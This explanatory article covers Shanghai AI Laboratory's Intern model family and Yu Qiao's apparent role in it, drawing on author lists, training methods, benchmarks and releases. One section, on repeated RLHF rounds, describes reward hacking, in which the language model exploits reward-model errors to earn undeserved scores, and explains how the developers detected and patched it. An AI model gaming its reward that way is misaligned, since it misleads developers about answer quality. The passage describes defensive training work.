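# Yu Qiao and the Shusheng (InternLM) models of Shanghai AI Laboratory

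## Yu Qiao, the laboratory and the record of who built the models

Yu Qiao (乔宇) is a computer-vision researcher and lead scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. The laboratory publishes a family of large AI models called Shusheng (书生, "scholar") in Chinese and Intern in English. Some of the models work with text alone, others also take images, and the newest are for scientific research. Hundreds of people built them. Qiao is listed on several of the papers about the models, in two cases near the very end of the author list, where senior researchers usually appear. The author lists do not state who did what, so Qiao's own contribution is harder to establish.

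### From Tokyo to Shanghai

Qiao took two engineering degrees at Chongqing University and then a doctorate at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, according to *People / Alumni*, the list of former members of the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *Yu Qiao 0001*, an entry in the computer science bibliography DBLP, dates the doctorate to 2006. Qiao then spent a postdoctoral year at MMLab and moved to the University of Tokyo (the two sources name different graduate schools there). Qiao next joined the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with the title of professor and director. MMLab lists Qiao's interests in that period as handwriting recognition, statistical learning, computer vision and optimization.

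Qiao founded a multimedia laboratory in Shenzhen as a satellite of the Hong Kong one, according to *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*, a page on LabIndex, a third-party directory of AI researchers. MMLab's alumni entries support the connection between the two laboratories but do not confirm that Qiao founded the one in Shenzhen. They show that Shifeng Chen, Chunjing Xu and Wei Zhang all went from doctorates in Hong Kong to the Shenzhen laboratory between 2008 and 2010.

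Qiao's current title, "Lead Scientist", also comes from LabIndex, which is weaker evidence than an official page, so the title is only probable. DBLP confirms the employer and adds an affiliation with OpenGVLab, the laboratory's general-vision group, but it doesn't record jobs. Neither source describes Qiao's duties.

DBLP distinguishes at least six researchers named Yu Qiao, including one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in the same city, and labels this one 0001. Two 2025 papers under that entry may well be someone else's, since they concern eye movements and driving and share no co-authors with the vision-language papers around them. Raw totals for Qiao, such as the roughly 131,000 citations that LabIndex reports, may also include other people's work and should be read with a little caution.

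### The laboratory and its partners

Shanghai AI Laboratory dates from July 2020, according to LabIndex. It built its language models with other institutions. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists four institutions on its title page: the laboratory, the company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University in Shanghai.

Three of the four have ties to the Hong Kong laboratory where Qiao was a postdoc. SenseTime is a Chinese AI company that became known for face recognition. Its founder, Xiaoou Tang, supervised students at the Hong Kong laboratory, according to SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a biography from a Singapore AI conference. Lu was one of those students and now leads work on safe AI in Shanghai. Dahua Lin, the last author of the InternLM2 report, finished a master's degree at the Hong Kong laboratory in 2006, the year Qiao arrived.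 Lin later earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and returned to Hong Kong as an associate professor. MMLab also lists him as director of the joint laboratory that the university runs with SenseTime. Qiao and Lin therefore belonged to the same small community of computer vision researchers well before either signed a paper on language models.

Fudan is somewhat separate from this circle, and it has continued to contribute to the laboratory's output. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a model for research and engineering work, lists two Fudan addresses for correspondence. One appears to belong to Tao Gui, who is also an InternLM2 author.

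### The names of the models, and some terms

Intern is the umbrella name for the laboratory's models. InternLM (in Chinese 书生·浦语) is the line of text models, which the laboratory first published in 2023. InternVL is the line of general models that take images and text. Intern-S, the scientific line, includes Intern-S1 (2025), Intern-S1-Pro (2026) and Intern-S2 (2026). The laboratory's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Intern Large Models*, lists further offshoots, such as InternLM-Math for mathematics, along with software for training, running and testing models.

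A model's presence in the Hugging Face account "internlm" is weak evidence about who built it. Despite its name, the account holds about 130 models of many kinds, and not all of them descend from the laboratory's earlier work. One of them, Atria Dawn, does not carry the Intern name, and its developers started from a 744-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company Z.ai.

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. InternLM2 models have between 1.8 billion and 20 billion parameters, and Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with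 good answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters so that outsiders can run and adapt it, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data.

### Reading the author lists

In computer-science papers, the first author usually did the largest share of the work and the last usually supervised it. An alphabetical list doesn't show these roles. If a list is alphabetical except for the names at the end, somebody must have chosen to put those names there.

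The InternLM2 report lists 100 authors. The first 97 are in alphabetical order by surname, from Cai to Zou, with a couple of exceptions. The last three are Xipeng Qiu, Yu Qiao and Dahua Lin. In alphabetical order, Qiao would have been about 50th and Lin about 35th. Their positions at the end of the list, 99th and 100th, would normally mark them as senior authors.

The nature of this seniority is less certain. Qiu is a computer scientist at Fudan, Qiao works at the Shanghai laboratory, and Lin belongs to the Hong Kong university and its joint laboratory with SenseTime. The last three names together cover all four institutions on the title page. They may have directed the research together, or each may have been responsible for a partner's share of it. The order of names is consistent with either explanation.

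InternVL3, from April 2025, lists its authors in the customary order rather than alphabetically. DBLP's record has 51 names, beginning with Jinguo Zhu and Weiyun Wang and ending with Dahua Lin, Yu Qiao, Jifeng Dai and Wenhai Wang, which puts Qiao third from last. VisualPRM, a reward model (one that scores answers) for reasoning about images, came out a month earlier and ends with the same three names, Qiao, Dai and Wenhai Wang. On Mono-InternVL, a variant that appeared at a 2025 vision conference, Qiao is second from last. This steady pattern places Qiao among the senior figures of the InternVL line, though usually not in the final position.

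*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which describes one of the scientific models, lists about 175 people under a note that the order is alphabetical, though it is actually reverse alphabetical, from Zou to Bai. Qiao, listed between Jiantao Qiu and Biqing Qi, follows that order, as do Lin and the laboratory's director, Bowen Zhou. The list therefore shows that Qiao was an author but gives no indication of rank.

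*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) lists about 125 names, this time in ordinary alphabetical order, and Qiao is not among them. The list includes other senior people, Lin and Zhou, so Qiao's absence suggests that Qiao had little or no direct part in that model. It does not show that Qiao had left the laboratory or stopped working on other models.

| Model | Date of report | Authors | Qiao's place | Stated role | Source of the list |
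|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | March 2024 | 100 | 99th, outside the alphabetical run | None on the title page | Cai and colleagues |
| InternVL3 | April 2025 | 51 | 49th, in a list not ordered by alphabet | None in the bibliography | DBLP |
| Intern-S1-Pro | March 2026 | About 175 | Where the alphabet puts the name | None | *Intern-S1-Pro* |
| Intern-S2-Preview | August 2026 | About 125 | Absent | None | *Intern-S2-Preview* |

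### The claims of Lin and Zhou

Lin's credit for the language models rests mainly on being listed last in the InternLM2 paper. If the custom of listing senior authors last is applied strictly, Lin was the most senior author and Qiao, listed second to last, came next. That difference in position is weak evidence for ranking them, and in a project with several partners it may reflect negotiation as much as work.

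By contrast, Tsinghua University's *Intern-S Series* (2025), an entry on Zhou's pages at the university, explicitly names Zhou as leader of the Intern-S team. Zhou's list of selected work there, Tsinghua University's *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies*, repeats this and also names Zhou as leader of the Intern-VL team, for a series of models it dates from 2022 to 2025.

These are a professor's own institutional pages, which tend to present their subject favorably, but the technical record supports Zhou's role in Intern-S. The same list credits Zhou with a 2024 article that introduced SAGE, a plan for combining general and specialist abilities in one system, and the developers of Intern-S1-Pro say their model follows that framework. The model also encodes token positions with a method from a 2024 paper on which Zhou is the last author. Because these ideas shaped both the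 overall plan and a working part of the model, Zhou has a good claim to have led it.

The InternVL claim looks weaker. Zhou became director and chief scientist of the laboratory in April 2024, according to the career history in Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, roughly two years after the period began. InternVL3 came out a year after his appointment and lists 51 authors, but Zhou is not among them. A director can lead a team administratively without signing its papers, so the claim may still be true. But judging by the InternVL author lists, the senior scientists closest to the work were more likely Qiao, Dai and Wenhai Wang than Zhou.

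Citations also give some evidence of who influenced the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the developers generated many of the image descriptions with a captioning model built on a method whose last author is Lin. They used InternVL3.5, a later model in the InternVL line, to describe the scientific images. *Intern-S1-Pro* lists OS-ATLAS, a 2024 paper on models that operate computer screens, with Qiao as last author, among the sources for its general benchmarks. This evidence suggests that Qiao influenced the scientific models through earlier vision work and testing, while Zhou influenced their design. But citations are a rough measure of influence, and they don't record what people decided in meetings.

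### What a signature can prove

Authorship shows that Qiao accepted a share of public responsibility for a paper and that the other authors agreed to this. A senior place in an otherwise alphabetical list shows standing. Neither shows whether Qiao chose the research direction or instead hired the team, secured the computers or read the final draft.

Qiao has published so much that hands-on work on most of it is unlikely. By 2025 Qiao's DBLP entry had 138 journal articles, 425 conference papers and 514 preprints, with much overlap between the last two groups. From the start of January 2025 to the middle of April, when InternVL3 appeared, it lists 27 preprints, or about one every four days. Their subjects include video generation, robot manipulation, abdominal scans, driving simulation and web text in less common languages. The record fits a person who directs or advises many groups at once,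 and Qiao's involvement could vary a great deal from one paper to the next. It may have been considerable for InternVL3, but this is inferred only from how often Qiao co-authored papers with the same senior colleagues.

Better records of who did what are possible. *Atria Dawn* draws on 769 task records from 56 participants and distinguishes who proposed a method from who chose it. In 55.4% of decisions about methods, AI agents proposed and humans then selected; humans made the final choice in 85.5%. The study examines how people and AI agents divided the work, rather than which scientist deserved credit, and reports its results as totals. Asking the people who built InternLM2 or InternVL3 who proposed and who chose their methods would reveal far more about Qiao's part than any place in an author list. The two Intern-S reports each have an "Author Contributions" section, but it contains only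 names.

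## The InternLM language models: training, releases and mathematical reasoning

The laboratory developed its first language model, the 104-billion-parameter InternLM, with SenseTime and three universities. It came out on 7 June 2023, according to Liu (2024) in the Yicai news article *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*. The technical report, *InternLM* (2023), names only the "InternLM Team" as its author, so it doesn't show whether Qiao took part.

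The report does link Qiao to the name, though. The team took the prefix "Intern" from an earlier general vision model, for which it cited three papers on general vision, image models and video. Qiao is the last author of all three, and so was a senior figure in the research that gave the language models their name, whatever part Qiao played in the first InternLM model.

### The models of 2023

The team trained InternLM on 1.6 trillion tokens, three-quarters of them web text. Its context window, the amount of text it could handle at once, was only about 2,000 tokens. The team pretrained the model in phases, adjusting the data mix for each phase based on what it had learned from the previous one.

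The model did well on exams, especially Chinese ones. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, it scored 62.7 against ChatGPT's 54.4. It was weak at mathematics. On the MATH competition problems included in a wider set of exams, it scored 4.5, against 26.4 for ChatGPT and 35.7 for GPT-4. The team acknowledged a significant gap from GPT-4 and attributed part of it to the model's short context window.

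Outsiders could not test any of this, because the team had published only documentation and not the model, according to The Decoder's *With InternLM, China enters the race for large language models*. The models they could download in 2023 were much smaller. The first had 7 billion parameters and an 8,000-token window, and was trained on "trillions" of tokens, according to its model card, which gives no exact figure. The second, InternLM-20B, followed on 20 September and was trained on over 2.3 trillion tokens. Its developers gave it 60 layers, while models of 7 or 13 billion parameters usually had 32 or 40. They argued in its model card that extra depth helps when the number of parameters is limited. They evidently did not hold this view firmly, since the 20B version of InternLM2 has 48 layers.

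### From InternLM2 to InternLM3

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | June 2023, documentation only | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | First language model in the family |
| InternLM-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | "Trillions" | First open weights |
| InternLM-20B | 20 September 2023 | 20 billion | Over 2.3 trillion | Deeper network |
| InternLM2 | 17 January 2024 (7B, 20B); 31 January (1.8B) | 1.8, 7 and 20 billion | 2.0 to 2.6 trillion | Long context, conditional reward model |
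| InternLM2.5 | 3 July 2024 (7B); August (1.8B, 20B) | 1.8, 7 and 20 billion | Not given | Million-token context, web research |
| InternLM3 | 15 January 2025 | 8 billion | 4 trillion | Optional "deep thinking" |

InternLM2.5's 7B base model scored 34.0 on the mathematics benchmark MATH when given four worked examples, up from 20.2 for InternLM2's 7B base model. According to InternLM's GitHub page, there is also a chat version with a context window of a million tokens. Using the full window takes four high-end GPUs, more than most home users have.

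InternLM3 can either answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first, which is called thinking mode. In thinking mode it scored 83.0 on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, against 72.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only InternLM3's score is marked as using thinking mode. InternLM3 also cost over 75% less to train than models of similar size, according to InternLM's documentation, which gives no calculation. Training cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the claim implies that those models were trained on more than 16 trillion tokens.

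Neither InternLM2.5 nor InternLM3 seems to have its own report with named authors. The laboratory asks users of InternLM2.5 to cite the InternLM2 report, and the InternLM page that hosts InternLM3's weights links to that report too. The evidence for a role in the text models is therefore Qiao's senior place in the InternLM2 author list.

### Data and pretraining for InternLM2

Chinese and English web pages supplied about 86% of InternLM2's ordinary training text by volume. Cai and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, identified its language, and applied simple rules to remove pages with odd line breaks, characters or punctuation. They then compared compact fingerprints of the documents to find near-copies, and kept only the most recent version of each.

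Safety filtering came next, using lists of about 13 million blocked web domains and 36,289 blocked words, and two classifiers, one for toxic text and one for pornographic text. Finally, two classifiers trained on human ratings removed advertising and badly written pages. Computer code had its own quality scores. The worst 13% was removed, and the best 17% appeared more than once in training.

Pretraining had three phases. In the first, which took about 90% of the steps, the model saw passages of at most 4,096 tokens. In the second, which took the next 9%, half of the data could run to 32,000 tokens and the rest stayed short. Some long documents are unrelated texts joined together by a faulty download, so Cai and colleagues used a language model to test whether each segment made the next one easier to predict. If it made prediction harder, they discarded the text.

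The last phase used 24 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, mostly on science and technical subjects. It raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 36.0 to 70.8.

Some of that jump probably came from training on very similar problems. Cai and colleagues measured the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts a text, on different parts of GSM8K. During the last phase, the 7B model's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on the training problems, but only from 1.73 to 1.48 on the test problems. This gap suggests that the model was trained on the training problems or close copies of them. There is no sign that it was trained on the test problems, because its loss was almost the same (1.46) on imitation problems written by GPT-4. Using the training problems is legitimate, but it makes the new score a poorer guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

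### Finding one fact in 200,000 tokens

Cai and colleagues used a "needle in a haystack" test to measure how well InternLM2 recalls information from long texts. They hid one fact in a text and asked the model about it at the end. Varying the text's length and the fact's position shows where a model starts to miss it. The texts were Chinese articles totalling up to 200,000 tokens, about six times the longest passage in training. InternLM2 found the fact nearly every time. Liu reported that Lin, at the launch, described this ability to extract key information as a way to widen the model's uses.

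The test involves a single lookup and hardly any reasoning. InternLM2 did less well on LongBench, which also includes summaries and questions about several documents. The 7B chat model scored 46.1, slightly below the 48.4 of a Chinese rival, ChatGLM3-6B, and the larger 20B model scored lower still, at 44.8.

### One reward model for conflicting preferences

The developers then fine-tuned InternLM2 on 10 million examples of instructions and answers, covering conversation, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Next, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

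Human preferences can conflict. A frank answer to a question about household poisons may be both the most helpful and the most dangerous. Meta dealt with this in Llama 2 by using separate reward models, which adds to the cost of training.

InternLM2 has a single reward model that receives a different written instruction for each kind of preference. Cai and colleagues built it from the fine-tuned chat model, which could already follow instructions, by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single score. They trained it on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers from fields such as dialogue, poetry, code and mathematics. During reinforcement learning, they gave the reward model the instruction for the relevant field before each question and answer, but did not include that instruction in the language model's input.

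The reward model learns from the gap between two scores. If r₁ is its score for the answer that people preferred and r₂ its score for the other, it gives the human choice a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The ranking loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))^γ × ln P

where Cai and colleagues set γ to 2. The part in brackets shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already gets right.

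Suppose an easy pair has scores of 3.0 and 0.8. The gap of 2.2 gives P = 0.90, and an ordinary ranking loss would be −ln 0.90, or 0.105. The bracket is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the actual loss is about 0.004. For a hard pair with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, P is 0.55 and the ordinary loss would be 0.598. The squared bracket is 0.81, so the actual loss is about 0.48. The hard pair counts about 115 times as much as the easy one, compared with less than six times under an ordinary loss. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, P falls below ½, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is not reduced. The weighting stops a large number of easy pairs from dominating the training.

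A second term keeps every score x between −5 and 5:

L_penalty = −(ln(x + 5) + ln(5 − x))

The penalty grows without limit as the score x approaches either end of the range. Its weight in the total loss is 0.02, so it has little effect until a score is very close to one end. Because the range is fixed, the developers can replace one reward model with another without changing their other training settings.

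To see whether the instructions helped, Cai and colleagues trained the 7B reward model with and without them and measured how often each version agreed with human judgments.

| Test data | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | 73.26 | 75.10 |
| Harmless conversation | 72.48 | 73.19 |
| Summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 |
| Replies on Reddit | 69.24 | 75.76 |
| Steps in mathematics | 72.11 | 77.18 |

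The instructions helped everywhere, but they helped least on harmlessness, even though the design was motivated by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. That conflict looks real, since UltraRM, another group's reward model, scored 75.02 on helpfulness and 37.02 on harmlessness, which is worse than chance. A stronger argument for the InternLM2 design is that one model can learn from very different kinds of data. The design leaves open which instruction to use for a question that seems to need two, such as the one about poisons.

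### Repeated rounds against reward hacking

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. This is called reward hacking, and it makes the scores rise while the answers get worse. The problem tends to grow during training because the language model produces more of whatever scores best, including answers unlike any that people have compared.

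Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of RLHF. After each round, they looked for tricks the language model had used to earn undeserved scores. They compared answers from early and late in the round to build 20 to 100 preference pairs that exposed each trick, and added these to the reward model's training data. They found this was enough to largely stop the trick, though they gave no before-and-after measurements.

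The developers used a slower process to improve the reward model in general. Professional annotators compared answers from several stages of training, including the latest and strongest. These comparisons took too long to be used in the same round, so each round used those that were ready when it began.

The finished chat models did better in open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model, the 20B model's win rate rose from 8.0% after fine-tuning to 21.8% after RLHF. Exam results hardly changed. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, such as using certain keywords or capital letters, the score fell from 48.7 to 42.2. RLHF seems to have made the answers more appealing to a judge but less exact. In discussing IFEval, Cai and colleagues emphasized the higher score from before RLHF.

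### OREAL: learning from the final answer

In mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is right, which avoids part of the problem. According to the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), such rule-based checks are highly reliable, while learned reward models are more open to hacking. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training method, *OREAL* (Outcome REwArd-based reinforcement Learning), on these checks.

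The model attempts each problem several times. An attempt counts as a success if its final answer is right, and the steps in between are not graded. The model then learns to imitate its own successful attempts. Lyu and colleagues proved that, with yes-or-no feedback, imitating successful attempts is enough to reach the best possible policy under a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

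The model can also learn from failed attempts, but collecting successes from repeated attempts distorts the balance between successes and failures. The method therefore rescales the rewards for failures so that both update the model consistently.

Long solutions are also harder to learn from, because a single verdict covers the whole text and a solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps. OREAL therefore adds a reward model that estimates which tokens mattered most, and concentrates the learning on them. Lyu and colleagues also used a large Qwen model, alongside fixed rules, to judge whether final answers were correct. OREAL thus still uses learned scores, though it relies on them less than ordinary RLHF does.

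In February 2025 the method produced a 7B model that solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at the first attempt. Lyu and colleagues said no model of that size had reached this score through reinforcement learning before, and it matched models with 32 billion parameters. Their own 32B model reached 95.0%, ahead of earlier 32B models trained on a stronger model's answers. The two scores differ by only five problems, so the test could barely distinguish between the models any more.

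The results are better evidence about the method than about InternLM, because the InternLM line has no 32B model, and one of the two 7B models the team released began as a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The reinforcement learning itself took fairly little compute, with 90 steps for a 7B model taking about nine hours on 32 GPUs.

The OREAL team's own citation lists ten authors and shortens the rest to "others". Qiao is not among the ten but may still have been an author. At least six of the ten also co-wrote the InternLM2 report, which suggests considerable continuity in the team.

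### What "open" covered

The laboratory published its models' weights from the 7B model of 2023 onwards. For InternLM2, it released the 7B and 20B models at four stages: after general pretraining, after the final pretraining phase, after fine-tuning and after RLHF. Outsiders can therefore measure what each stage changed. In July 2024, the laboratory added InternLM2 reward models in three sizes. For InternLM3, it released only a single instruction-following model.

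The laboratory also published much of its software. InternEvo trains models at large scale, XTuner fine-tunes them, and LMDeploy runs the finished models. Lagent is used to build agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. In one test on 1,024 GPUs, Cai and colleagues found that InternEvo used 53% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with about 36% for Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

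Data was the main gap in the releases. Cai and colleagues described their filters in detail, but the laboratory's lists of releases include neither the pretraining text nor the 2.4 million preference pairs. Without the pretraining text, outsiders cannot repeat the training or search the text directly for test questions. The OREAL team did release the problems it used for reinforcement learning, along with its code, final models and two of the fine-tuned models from which that training began.

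The laboratory loosened its commercial terms over time. For the 2023 and 2024 releases, its repository put the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without asking permission. The weights were open for academic research and free for commercial use, but companies had to apply for a licence through a form. The model card for InternLM2's 20B base model repeats these terms. InternLM3's weights and the OREAL project are also under Apache 2.0, so companies don't need to apply to use them commercially.

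## The vision, multimodal and scientific models

Qiao's field is computer vision, and the Intern models began there. In 2022 the laboratory opened OpenGVLab, a platform on which it published general vision models, which are single networks that can perform many visual tasks after a little further training. Intern 2.5 followed in March 2023, with 3 billion parameters and a mean average precision (mAP) above 65 out of 100 on COCO, a standard test of finding and labelling objects in photographs.

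Intern 2.5 was built around a network called InternImage. An ordinary convolution, the classic operation in image recognition, combines each point of an image with a fixed grid of neighbours. InternImage learns how far to shift each point of that grid and how much weight to give it, so it can follow an object's outline or draw on distant parts of the picture. Most large vision models of the time used transformers, the design behind language models, but InternImage showed that convolutions could also work in models that large.

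*China Daily* presented Intern 2.5 as SenseTime's model, but the InternImage paper came from the laboratory, SenseTime and several universities. Qiao is last author of that paper and of two other Intern papers, so Qiao's link to this model is better documented than the link to any of the language models.

### How InternVL reads an image

InternVL, which first appeared in December 2023, joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder, InternViT, turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the model then processes them together with the user's question.

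InternVL 1.5, described in a 2024 paper, cuts images into square tiles of 448 pixels a side. For a picture of 800 by 1,300 pixels, the software picks the grid closest to it in shape, two tiles by three, and resizes the picture to 896 by 1,344 to fit. It then adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture as a seventh tile to preserve the overall layout.

The encoder divides each tile into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each with its own vector. Merging every two-by-two block of vectors leaves 256 per tile, so the language model receives 7 × 256 = 1,792 image tokens.

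The developers allowed up to 12 tiles plus the copy (3,328 tokens) in training and up to 40 plus the copy (10,496 tokens) in use. The larger total exceeds the 8,000-token window of the first downloadable InternLM.

The basic design stayed the same up to InternVL3.5, in August 2025, but the training changed considerably. Earlier versions added vision to a language model that had already finished its text training. The developers trained InternVL3 on text and images together in a single pretraining stage. InternVL3.5 added two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first on stored answers and the second on answers the model had just produced. One variant also has a router that picks out the tiles that need full detail and cuts the others from 256 tokens to 64. Compressing four of the seven tiles above would reduce the picture from 1,792 tokens to 1,024.

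### Whose language models they were

The language half of these systems came increasingly from other developers.

| Release | Date | Language model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 1.5 | April 2024 | InternLM2 (20B) |
| InternVL2 | July 2024 | InternLM for three of seven sizes; Qwen, Phi-3, Yi and Llama for the rest |
| InternVL2.5 | December 2024 | InternLM2.5 for three of seven sizes; Qwen2.5 for four |
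| InternVL3 | April 2025 | InternLM3 for one of seven sizes; Qwen2.5 for six |
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | Qwen3 (235B) |
| InternVL3.5 | August 2025 | Qwen3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS for one size |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | Intern-S1, and so Qwen3 |
| Intern-S2-Preview (35B) | 2026 | Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview (397B) | July 2026 | Not stated, very probably Qwen3.5 |

Even in 2024, the largest InternVL models did not use InternLM, which had no version above 20 billion parameters. By mid-2025, Alibaba's Qwen had replaced InternLM entirely in the InternVL series.

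The 397-billion-parameter model is the only one whose base model is uncertain, because neither its technical report nor its model card, InternLM's *Intern S2 Preview 397B*, names one. But the card for the smaller model, *Intern-S2-Preview*, describes that model as "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5", and Qwen3.5 has a version with exactly 397 billion parameters. The technical report also mentions Gated DeltaNet, a component that Qwen3.5 uses. The larger model therefore very likely started from Qwen3.5 too.

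The scientific models therefore do not inherit InternLM's parameters, but some of the same people worked on them, using some of the same software, including XTuner and LMDeploy. Intern-S1 also took its vision encoder from InternVL, which belongs to Qiao's branch of the model family. Intern-S1-Pro soon replaced that encoder with one that processes each image at its original resolution instead of cutting it into fixed tiles.

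### Intern-S1-Pro: a trillion parameters, 22 billion at a time

The laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it processes each token with only a few of its sub-networks, or "experts", in this case eight of 512. About 22 billion of its trillion parameters are active for each token, so it needs far less computation to run than its size suggests.

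A router, a small scoring component, chooses experts separately for every token. It learns those choices in training, and nobody assigns experts to fields such as chemistry. The city's article is therefore misleading when it compares the experts to 512 specialists from various fields, eight of whom the model uses for each scientific problem.

The developers made the model by enlarging Intern-S1, which had a quarter as many experts. They copied existing experts into eight groups, giving each group copies of those that Intern-S1 had ranked first or second for a token. The copies were nearly alike at first and diverged after some training. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method did slightly better than the model before expansion. Spreading the experts ranked first to eighth across the groups lowered the score by over 20 points. *Intern-S1-Pro* offers the plausible explanation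 that experts often ranked first are the best trained and every group needs some.

The groups also prevent uneven load across devices. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so the developers spread the experts over eight devices, with 64 on each. If a batch has 1,000 tokens and each token uses eight experts, each expert layer has to process 8,000 calls, ideally 1,000 per device. An ordinary router picks the eight highest-scoring experts wherever they are. If the popular ones share a device, that device might receive 2,500 calls while another receives 300. The other devices then wait for the busiest, which may also run out of memory.

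Grouped routing selects the best expert from each group of 64, so each token goes to exactly one expert on each device, regardless of how the router scores the experts. This balances the load across devices but not across experts, since one expert could still receive most of its group's tokens.

Under this restriction, a token whose two best experts are in the same group can use only one of them. Of all the possible sets of eight experts, only about one in 400 has exactly one from each group. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports much steadier training in return, and a loss of only about 20% in training efficiency for a model four times the size of its predecessor.

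The developers also changed how the router learns. Normally only the chosen experts' scores receive a clear training signal, so a router choosing among 512 experts learns slowly. The model still uses only eight experts to compute its answer, but the training correction now passes through all 512 scores.

They then trained the enlarged model on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. About 270 billion of those tokens came from figures in scientific PDFs, paired with new descriptions because the published captions often discuss a result without describing what the figure shows.

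### The biology comparison

The laboratory calls Intern-S1-Pro a "specializable generalist", its term for a general model that also does specialist tasks well. The main evidence that a generalist can beat a specialist is a comparison with Biology-Instruction, a model built for tasks on DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same underlying data, and Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 tasks, compared with 39.24 for Biology-Instruction.

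The specialist was still ahead on four tasks. The largest gap was in sorting non-coding RNA into families, where it scored 63.09 against 34.50. It also led on interactions between RNA and proteins (74.26 against 58.51) and, by smaller margins, on RNA modification and on interactions between two kinds of DNA region that control genes.

Two protein tasks account for nearly half of the overall difference. The specialist scored 2.57 on fluorescence prediction, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14, and 19.79 on enzyme classification, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 72.70. A score of 2.57 looks more like a failure to learn the task than a limit of specialist models in general. Without these two tasks, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8, which is still substantial.

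The comparison doesn't show that generality caused the lead. Intern-S1-Pro is a much larger model, and its developers had rewritten the biology data in more fluent language without changing its content. Either difference could have raised the scores, even without training on chemistry, geology or general text. A fair test would train a model of the same size on the rewritten biology data alone. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports no such test, so its conclusion that general and specialist abilities strengthen each other goes further than the evidence. The results do support the weaker claim that one general model can learn these tasks without a separate specialist for each field.

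Later results suggest that size was not the whole explanation. The 397-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview averaged 56.92 on the same benchmark with well under half the parameters, and a comparison of the two reports shows that it outperformed the older specialist model on all 21 tasks. But *Intern-S2-Preview* does not report whether the model was trained on the same biology data.

The same report contains evidence that specialist models remain useful. Its developers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter biology module and left the main model unchanged. Both predict the next token, and a small router sets the weight of each prediction. The average score rose to 60.32, with gains on fourteen tasks and losses on seven, including four of the five protein tasks.

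### Intern-S2

The laboratory launched the 397B model at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on or before 17 July 2026, according to 网易's *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026). The technical report followed in August. The model is meant to work as an agent as well as answer questions.

One new stage of its training uses pictures of whole pages from scientific documents. The model learns to predict the next piece of the page as an image, so it can learn from tables, equations and layout that are easily lost when software extracts the text. Later, the developers trained two separate experts from the same checkpoint, one for reasoning and one for agent work, because training on both kinds of task at once can create conflicts. They then trained a single model to imitate both experts.

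A comparison with Qwen3.5-397B, its probable base, gives a rough idea of what the laboratory added.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Intern-S2-Preview-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sequences (Biology-Instructions) | 4.49 | 56.92 |
| Crystal structures (MP20) | 6.15 | 67.88 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.80 | 89.75 |
| Questions on microscope images (MicroVQA) | 68.71 | 68.81 |
| Mixed scientific images (SFE) | 62.97 | 61.67 |
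| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 51.30 | 67.42 |

The gains are very large on specialised scientific formats and large on agent work. There is hardly any difference on general knowledge and scientific images, so those abilities probably came from the base model. The laboratory ran the crystal test on its own internal evaluation set, which makes that result harder to check.

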